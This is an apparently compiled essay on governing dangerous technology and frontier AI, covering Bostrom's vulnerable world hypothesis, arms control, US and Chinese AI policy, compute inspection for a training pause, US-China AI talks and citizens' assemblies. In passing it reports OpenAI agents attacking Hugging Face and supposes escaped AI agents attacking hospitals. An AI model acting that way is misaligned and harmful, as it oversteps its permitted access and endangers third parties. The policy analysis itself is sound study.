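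Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to show what he means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or collected all the glass. Hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred or curiosity, or for ransom.

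His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

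- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very different motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

None of these features depends on private ownership or a belief in markets. A world of socialist states with rival armies would have all three.

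Bostrom also considers whether it would help to change what people want, as Pueyo hopes to do. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small part of their income, but causes civilisation to collapse if half the world's people take it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of them. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2%, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

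Bostrom sees only two general remedies. One is preventive policing that can intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous conflicts between states and hold states to their agreements. Policing would not help if a government itself had a reason to take a dangerous step. He gives a race to build superintelligence as a possible example.

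### The price in liberty

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would analyse the recordings and flag anything suspicious, and officers would then intervene. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

A system for stopping people who want to destroy cities would have to be very reliable. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and a system that stopped 99.9% of them would miss eight. If it also wrongly accused one person in 10,000, it would lock up 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might accept that ratio after losing a few major cities.

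He acknowledges the dangers. Surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion, or help an intolerant majority punish anyone who lived differently. A world government controlled by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better one. Even a system that governments built but kept switched off would carry a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before such a system could operate, but doesn't claim to know how well this would work. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the remedies would be worth having.

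The argument shows only that extreme measures would be needed to protect against every possible black ball. It sounds like a recommendation, so these caveats are easy to overlook. A government facing a single technology can often manage with milder measures. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. This arrangement would resemble drug licensing and leave markets, elections and sovereign states in place.

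He also remarks that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else. This is more troubling, because a government that took it as advice would have a reason to race for dominance.

### Weapons that states built for themselves

Rivalry between states can produce dangerous technology without much help from markets. Governments ordered and paid for the first nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the United States eventually responded by building one. DuPont charged a fee of one dollar to build the reactors that produced the plutonium. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union tested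 its own bomb in 1949.

Biological weapons are an even clearer case. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969. His advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for biological ones, and feared that poorer enemies could copy them cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling, but did not provide for inspectors.

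The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but could not prove it.

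Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

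A state with a planned economy broke a treaty it had helped to write, because its leaders distrusted their rival and expected nobody to catch them. No shareholder profited. The equipment made cheating easier, since the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Data centres pose a similar problem, because the same chips can train a medical model or one that attacks computer networks.

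Nuclear arms control did better, although the United States and the Soviet Union had opposite views about property and markets throughout. In 1963 they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left underground tests legal because small ones were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

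Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev went much further in 1987. Under their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today. Bostrom still calls this only limited disarmament, since eliminating most of the weapons earlier would have greatly reduced the danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026.

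Inspection probably explains much, but not all, of the difference between the two kinds of weapon. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because they had missiles on submarines, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. A small secret lead in AI might matter much more if the systems could improve themselves, and each side would then want stricter checks than the nuclear treaties had.

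### The American turn to industrial policy

If market doctrine were the main obstacle, AI should have become easier to contain as the United States abandoned parts of that doctrine. Hayek would have objected to most of the measures it adopted. In 2018 Congress strengthened the government's power to control exports of new technologies. In 2022 the Biden administration stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Congress approved about $39 billion in grants for chip factories in the United States. In 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants that the government had already promised. It also agreed to let Nvidia sell some chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

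The export controls slowed Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his problem and that money never had been. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the second-tier H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own. He thought the companies were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent has an interest in saying that the policy works. The lack of orders could also mean that China is becoming less dependent on American suppliers. If China succeeds in replacing them, Suleyman's choke points will stop working.

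The American measures were meant to speed up development at home, and the administration called its 2025 AI strategy "Winning the Race". The chip grants probably made little difference to the pace. Google's parent company alone expected to spend about five times as much in 2026 as the grants would pay out over several years. Faster permits for data centres and the government's refusal to require a licence may have mattered more, but nobody knows how fast American AI would have developed without these policies.

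Export controls could still help with safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader can be more careful when its lead is larger, so holding back China might give American companies time for tests and repairs. This works only if they use some of the lead to be more careful. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Bessent drew a different conclusion, saying "We must stay ahead" because American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which is wrong, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

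The move away from free markets has given the US government more power over AI companies without making containment the government's aim. In June 2026 it used that power to force Anthropic to take two models offline, but it has more often used it to help American companies or hold back Chinese ones. Owning shares in a chipmaker also gives the government a conflict of interest, because it gains when AI companies buy more chips.

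### China's approach

Private AI companies compete fiercely in China, but the government does not believe in leaving markets alone. In 2017 it announced that the country would lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2024 it started its third state fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Some cities give young companies vouchers for computing time.

The Chinese government also supports open models, and a national plan from August 2025 called for more open-source development. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can download and adapt them. Open models win users abroad and let Chinese companies build on one another's work when advanced chips are scarce.

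Openly released AI models are very hard to contain, because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer pointed out that matching a model's performance quickly becomes cheap. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than a sixtieth of its size.

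China's rules for AI are in some ways stricter than America's. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion have had to submit a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, a company must keep at least 2,000 questions for testing its model's output, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered with the national regulator.

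This comes close to the licensing requirement that Suleyman wants and Congress has never enacted. But the tests mostly concern censorship, such as whether a model will criticise the socialist system, although they also cover discrimination and privacy. The rules exempt research and any system a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a model that was good at designing viruses and use it internally without asking for approval under these rules. Official guidance has mentioned the danger of losing control of AI since 2024, but the guidance isn't binding.

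China could restrain its companies if it wanted to. In November 2020 regulators halted the finance company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to begin, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. They relaxed the campaign as economic growth slowed, which suggests that a one-party state also has to keep investors content. This is good evidence that abandoning neoliberal doctrine would not be enough to slow AI, but weaker evidence that rivalry is to blame, because China's leaders would want the growth even if the United States had no AI industry.

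### Can rivals agree to a pause?

An open letter in March 2023 asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. Bremmer and Suleyman argued a few months later that governments would not force the companies to stop. China and the United States both saw AI as a contest only one of them could win, so each would regard a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament".

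That objection applies to a country that stops alone. If both stopped and each could see that the other had done so, neither would be disarming unilaterally. Whether this is possible depends on inspection, and the best argument that it is comes from "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. His scheme checks whether anybody is training a model larger than the rules allow:

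1. Authorities track advanced chips from the few factories that can make them, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights of the model it is training.
3. Inspectors choose some chips and examine their snapshots.
4. The developer has to produce records of a permitted training run that explain those snapshots.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, finishing a run in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. The chips and their cooling might use as much electricity as 30,000 American homes, which would be difficult to hide. If the country had a million registered chips, inspectors who checked only 100 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been used in the run.

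Inspection gets harder over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. After four years at that rate, a developer could build an equally capable model with about 450 chips, and inspectors would have to check more than 6,000 chips to have the same chance of catching it. Lowering the permitted limit would soon bring universities and ordinary companies under the rule as well.

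Random checks also miss chips that were never registered, and a government might tamper with the devices that save the snapshots. Bremmer and Suleyman had already argued that nuclear arms control was a poor guide for AI, because private companies control AI models and the models are far easier to copy or steal than warheads. Private control looks like less of an obstacle since the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. Copying remains a problem, because a pause on training would do nothing about dangerous models that already exist.

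A pause on the largest training runs therefore seems verifiable for a few years, if both countries let inspectors into their data centres and chip factories. Inspectors could not track new ideas, so a pause on all AI progress seems impossible to verify. The narrower pause would still be valuable if researchers used the time to study the faults of current models, as Amodei suggests.

The political objection may be harder to meet than the technical one. According to an article in Mint, even if a pause were feasible in principle, there would be little hope of sustaining it while the United States and China "desperately fear falling behind each other". Martin Wolf, the *Financial Times*' chief economics commentator, is nearly as pessimistic about regulation in general. In a June 2026 column, also published in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he called for an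 AI disarmament treaty between the two countries but expected that attempts to regulate AI would "in all probability" fail. He thought AI was too general in its uses, and its development too fast and competitive, for people to control it. He did not consider how inspectors might check compliance with a treaty, so his pessimism is more a judgement about politics than an argument against Shavit's scheme.

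Wolf drew on the historian Niall Ferguson, who describes one arms race between a few companies and another between the United States and China. Ferguson thinks that the race between the countries largely explains the one between the companies, and that nobody can control the American companies without a US-China agreement. If he is right, rivalry between states would be the obstacle to remove first.

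But the companies had their own reasons to race. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and ChatGPT led Google to rush out its own chatbot in 2023. The American government suspended Anthropic's models without waiting for China to do anything similar. It is more convincing to claim only that the race with China gives companies their best argument against strict rules and gives officials a reason to believe it.

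Later that month, in his Financial Times column *We have to manage the AI revolution*, Wolf proposed something less drastic than a disarmament treaty. Companies would have to test new AI software before release, as drug companies test medicines, and owners and managers would be liable for the damage it caused. He wanted these rules to apply worldwide, ideally with the United States and China at the centre, but thought the EU could start without them. An agreement on testing would require less trust than a pause, because the United States and China could both keep developing AI.

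### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks became more ambitious in September 2026. Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed at a summit to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents (*US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says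 dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

An incident channel would be useful even to governments that trust each other very little. If American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody in Washington had ordered it. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before the two leaders met again that the dialogue should also help the countries share good methods for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. He added that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

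Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act on its own in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader but vaguer aim from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi had told Trump that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

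According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the military agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Nobody has publicly defined a "major" action or explained how one country could check that a person in the other had really made a decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it act faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The United States is also moving in this direction. Frudd reports that on 30 September, a few days after the first summit, it announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

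The agreement does not limit the training or release of any model, and the competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

Trump's remarks after the meeting show why a stronger agreement would be difficult. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. An agreement that China obeyed might address his concern about rivalry but not his concern about investment, because he would still have to decide how much value he was willing to lose.

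The nuclear talks also began modestly, with a hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis almost led to war. American inspectors were not stationed outside a Soviet missile factory until 1988.

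## Can public dialogue change how a technology is governed?

How much growth to give up for safety is partly a question of values, and two presidents discussed it in Shenzhen on behalf of everyone else. Many supporters of reform within the structure want ordinary people to have a say in such decisions between elections. One way to do this is a deliberative forum, in which citizens, usually chosen by lot, study a question, hear experts and make recommendations. More than 1,000 have taken place worldwide, according to DemNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI*.

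### How a forum works

A forum on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 followed the usual procedure. The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes these steps:

1. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office.
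2. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 offered to attend for four days.
3. A weighted lottery picked 40 of the volunteers, so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political position.
4. On the first weekend, members questioned researchers and two members of parliament, then worked in small groups to identify the main issues.
5. On the second weekend, they chose five issues, drafted proposals, voted, and edited the final wording together on a large screen.

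Only 2.5% of the people invited volunteered, and they were better educated and a little less right-wing than the other respondents. The lottery partly corrected for this, but it cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as trust in experts. A group of 40 is also small enough that, if 5% of people hold a certain view, about one random group in eight will include nobody who holds it.

A forum could improve policy by producing better judgements, because its members have time to learn and do not have to win an election. It could also make a hard choice more legitimate, since people who dislike the result can see that citizens like themselves weighed both sides. And politicians who want a change but are afraid to propose it could point to the forum's support.

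### Cremer and Kemp's argument

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that decisions about catastrophic risk should not rest with a small group of experts. It points out that most researchers who study human extinction work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, often with money from very rich donors, and that governments increasingly listen to these researchers. Cremer and Kemp first published the argument in 2021, when Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

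Cremer and Kemp think this matters because the field's influential definitions of risk reflect unusual values. Under Bostrom's definition, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". A billion years of peaceful, fairly equal life without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Probably few people would agree. A researcher who accepts the definition has a reason to reject a ban on dangerous technology, and may prefer surveillance instead.

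One proposal is to have deliberative assemblies consider policies against catastrophic risk, then ask a wider group of citizens to approve them. Its proponents give three reasons. Everybody bears the risk, so everybody should have a say. A diverse group makes fewer mistakes than a uniform one. Voters also act as a safeguard, because they are unlikely to accept a plan that could kill many of them.

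The claim about mistakes relies partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which people who get stuck at different points of a problem can help each other past them. The model assumes that everyone recognises a better answer once somebody finds it, but experts on AI safety often disagree about which answer is better.

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows how much a forum's conclusions depend on the information its members receive. Suppose 99 people vote independently, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two policies. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If misleading evidence reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. The people who choose a forum's speakers can therefore greatly influence what it concludes.

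The safety mechanism is also less reliable than Cremer and Kemp suggest. They cite the Patriot Act as an abuse of emergency powers, but an elected Congress passed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when voters were frightened. A forum that meets for several months might be calmer than a legislature after an attack.

Critics reply that forums are too slow and that their members lack technical knowledge. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, accepts this for some tasks. Finding out why an AI system failed needs specialists, and sharing the details with a forum could be dangerous. But citizens could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether officials kept within those limits. OpenAI's second training pause lasted only 11 days, which was too short for a forum to direct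 it, but a forum could have helped write a rule about when a company has to pause.

This division of labour seems sensible, but values and facts are hard to separate completely. Citizens deciding whether to accept a risk need to know roughly how large it is, and experts' estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ enormously.

### Britain's debate on modified crops

In 2003 the British government was deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops. It paid for a national debate, GM Nation?, overseen by a steering group of supporters, opponents and undecided people. New Statesman (2003) put the cost at £500,000, twice the original budget, and the organisers had struggled to get even that much. Michael Meacher, the environment minister until that summer, later called the funding "parsimonious" in an Open University programme. He thought the government did not want too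 many people to take part.

Anyone could attend the meetings. According to the campaign site GMWatch, 20,000 people went to 675 meetings and the organisers received 36,557 feedback forms. The official report described a public mood that "ranged from caution to doubt, through suspicion and scepticism, to hostility and rejection".

People who give up an evening to discuss GM crops probably have stronger views than most, so a team of independent evaluators commissioned an opinion survey straight after the debate. It found that 36% of people opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). That is a lot of opposition, but much less than the meetings suggested. The organisers had also set up ten small discussion groups that excluded people who knew much about the controversy, according to The Open University. Their members became more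 worried about the risks as they learned more, so the concern was not limited to the kind of people who attended the open meetings.

In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize, with conditions. It refused to approve GM beet and oilseed rape if they were grown the way they had been in field trials, because the weedkillers used on them had reduced wildlife. The maize's developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents of GM crops largely got what they wanted, but the trials and Bayer's decision explain the result better than the debate does. According to GMWatch, the evaluators also thought that government statements at the time could have undermined the debate's credibility.

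### Ireland's Citizens' Assembly

Since 1983 Ireland's constitution had given a foetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman, which ruled out nearly all abortions. Only a referendum could change this, and few party leaders wanted to take up the issue. In 2016 parliament created a Citizens' Assembly, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, with 99 members whom a polling company recruited to match the population. The members received expenses but no pay. Abortion was the first of their five topics, and the whole assembly cost about €2 million.

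Over five weekends, members listened to doctors, lawyers, campaigners and recordings of women who had faced the decision. In April 2017, 64% of those voting recommended that abortion be legal for any reason, and most of them favoured a time limit. Many politicians and journalists had expected a more cautious recommendation.

Parliament's 2016 resolution had required a committee of both houses to consider the report and bring its conclusions back for debate. The committee proposed legalising abortion on request up to 12 weeks. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban, and the new law took effect the following January.

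The assembly probably influenced politicians more than voters. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three quarters of voters said their views had not changed in the past five years. But the assembly gave politicians evidence that ordinary people who had listened to both sides would support a fairly liberal law. Micheál Martin, then leader of the opposition, backed repeal in January 2018, although many in his party disagreed.

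The assembly's members and method were much the same for its other topics, but the results differed. Parliament also set up a special committee for the climate proposals, many of which influenced the government's 2019 climate plan. The proposals on fixed terms for parliament had no such committee and led to no change. Good deliberation alone was evidently not enough to change policy, though parliament may have created committees only for the topics it already cared about.

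### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that had begun over a fuel tax. He asked 150 citizens chosen by lot how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The budget was about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. The citizens met for seven long weekends, worked with lawyers and produced 149 proposals.

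Macron had promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations, but no law required him to keep that promise. In June 2020 he rejected three proposals, including a 4% tax on large dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. Ministers and parliament then weakened or dropped many others.

Estimates of how many proposals France adopted vary widely. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of citizens' assemblies, says that more than 60% are now policy, which would be about 90 proposals. In March 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only 10% unchanged, or about 15, and another 37% in a weaker form. Together these make 47%, so much of the disagreement is about whether a weakened proposal counts. Measures adopted later may explain part of the remaining gap.

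For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The law reduced this to two and a half hours, and the ban covered only three routes. This result can be counted as a success or a failure. The convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

A forum on frontier AI would resemble the French climate convention more than the Irish assembly. Many of the French proposals would have cost airlines, carmakers and shareholders money, whereas no large industry stood to lose from legal abortion in Ireland. Macron and parliament rejected or weakened several proposals that would have imposed costs on business, as structural dependence predicts.

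### Deliberations on AI

Journalists discovered that local government staff in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and even to draft policy. In July 2025, the council of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, voted 3 to 1 to ask a citizens' assembly for rules on AI, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). The non-profit Civic Genius ran the assembly over three weekends in spring 2026. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 members each received $500. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 people began, so more than a quarter may have dropped out.

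Members passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% support. They wanted people to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when AI helped answer an email, and a new oversight board to classify the county's AI systems by risk. A proposal that AI should not replace whole departments fell one vote short, with support from 79% of the 29 people voting.

KNKX reports that some members changed their minds. Hillary Moralez had hoped to stop the county using AI altogether but came to see its value for translation, while the software engineer Dhruv Raithatha began to give more weight to its social effects. Other members were frustrated that no county employees spoke and that the facilitators kept steering discussion away from the environmental effects of data centres, so a few wrote their own proposals for an appendix.

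Council members promised to consider turning the recommendations into law. In July the council recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but this did not commit it to adopting any of the recommendations.

The Swiss members made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent audit body and a levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. On average, they viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the beginning. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but the head of the centre that organised the forum was also one of its main speakers. One proposal asked for lasting public funding for AI research and included EPFL among its examples. This may have been the members' honest view, but the proposal would have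 been easier to trust if someone else had organised the forum. The results are only a "working basis" for later debate.

In November 2026, about 150 EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, after discussing topics that included AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that these will "inform" the Commission's work, which again does not commit it to adopting any of them. In Utah, a coalition of non-profits started pilot forums on AI, according to The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making*.

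Among public dialogues about technology, one in Taiwan has the best claim to have changed a law. In March 2024 the digital ministry invited people by text message to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. According to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, about 450 people took part online, and most wanted platforms to verify who was advertising. Parliament passed a law requiring this in July. The ministry already wanted to act, and victims of fraud were angry, so the forum may have influenced the details of the law more than the decision to pass one.

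Companies have held their own consultations. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) mentions a programme that Meta ran with Stanford University and that several companies have since joined. Rose, who used to work for Meta and now works for IBM, argues that the public should set values and priorities and leave the technical work to experts. He expects this to make people more willing to use AI, which gives companies a good commercial reason to consult the public but little reason to ask whether they should build a product at all.

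In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. It trained an experimental model on the results, and in 2024 added one of the principles, on helping people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI changed parts of its rules for model behaviour in 2025, after asking more than 1,000 people to compare possible answers. Both consultations led to changes in the rules for how models talk, but neither covered when to delay a model.

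### When governments act on the results

A public forum's chances of changing policy seem to depend heavily on whether the government has committed in advance to a next step. Of the forums discussed below, British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform had the firmest commitment. Its members recommended a new voting system in 2004, and their proposal automatically went to a referendum.

| Forum | Next step fixed in advance | Result |
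|---|---|---|
| GM Nation?, 2003 | A written reply from the government | One crop approved, then withdrawn by its developer |
| British Columbia, 2004 | A referendum needing 60% support | 57.7% voted yes, so the old system stayed |
| Ireland on abortion, 2016–17 | A parliamentary committee and a debate | Referendum and new law |
| France on climate, 2019–20 | A president's promise | Some proposals adopted, many weakened or dropped |
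| Switzerland on AI, 2025 | None | A working basis for later debate |
| Snohomish County on AI, 2026 | The council receives the report | Recognition by the council |

A fixed step makes it hard for a government to ignore a forum but does not guarantee change. British Columbia's voters came close to approving the new system, but it was not adopted. In 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes by large majorities, although both had grown out of a later citizens' assembly. The government had reworded the assembly's proposals, particularly on support for carers.

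It is also hard to tell how much the fixed step itself achieves, because governments may bind themselves mainly when they expect a result they will like. Rowe et al. (2005), who worked on the evaluation of GM Nation?, found that the benefits of such exercises are hard to measure and that rigorous evaluations are rare. The examples in the table are too few and too different to settle the question.

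For frontier AI, a legislature could promise to vote on a forum's recommendations by a certain date and publicly explain any it rejected. The parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking community has had a similar duty since 2019, so such a commitment is compatible with elected government. The forum could, for example, recommend the maximum level of risk that Clark and Hadfield's private regulators would have to enforce.

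The legislature would have to make that promise before it knew what the members would recommend. Ireland's parliament did so after years of protest over abortion law. The protests grew after Savita Halappanavar died in 2012 in a hospital that had refused her an abortion during a miscarriage. By 2016, politicians found it harder to avoid the issue than to refer it to a citizens' assembly of 99 members of the public.

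## Can political mobilisation force reform?

Movements, the ninth of Suleyman's ten steps, rely on the kind of pressure Irish protesters put on their politicians. He argues that large social changes have usually happened because people deliberately demanded them, but the "we" he calls on does not exist yet. Building it would take political mobilisation, meaning organised pressure on decision-makers through votes, protest, strikes, boycotts, lawsuits or local opposition.

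### From concern to law

A public worry usually becomes law in five stages:

1. Many people come to want a change.
2. Some of them care enough to switch their vote, give money or turn up at a meeting. Political scientists call this salience.
3. They form organisations that can agree on a demand and keep pressing it.
4. The organisations confront somebody who has the power to decide, and threaten a loss such as an election defeat or a strike.
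5. The decision-maker adopts a rule, and somebody enforces it.

If a campaign had a 50% chance of completing each of the four steps from public opinion to law, only one in 16 would succeed. Many never complete the first step. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 68,000 want stricter rules for AI and 8,000 think the rules already go too far. If 2% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group would switch their vote over the issue, a politician would lose 1,360 votes by blocking regulation and 1,600 by supporting it, and so would do better by siding with the smaller group.

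Other campaigns fail at the last stage, because several bodies have to agree on a law and an opponent can block it by winning over one of them. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014) compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in American policy with what the government later did, and reported that changes with 80% public support happened only about 43% of the time.

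### Does protest change anything?

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already moving their way. "Do Political Protests Matter?" (2013), by Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues, used rainfall to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a movement for lower taxes and smaller government, held rallies across the United States. The researchers compared places where it rained that day with places that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed dry. They found that the dry places had bigger rallies, and that each extra protester brought the Republicans an estimated 7 to 14 extra votes in 2010. Members of Congress from those places also voted more conservatively.

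In "Agenda Seeding" (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. But violent protests in 1968 probably shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%.

Those two movements were unusually successful. In "Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States" (2024), Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons studied 14 American movements from 2017 to 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration and the environment. They found that protests led to a great deal of online activity but almost never changed people's opinions or votes. The exception was the wave of protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020.

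This result is less discouraging for AI than for most causes, because campaigners who want stricter rules already have most of the public on their side. They mainly need attention, which protests seem to be good at attracting.

### The Nuclear Freeze

The closest precedent for a mass campaign against a weapons technology began in 1980, when the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check that the other had complied. This freeze was easy to understand, while many earlier arms control proposals had been too technical for most people to follow. Because it applied to both countries, it also answered the charge that campaigners wanted America to disarm alone.

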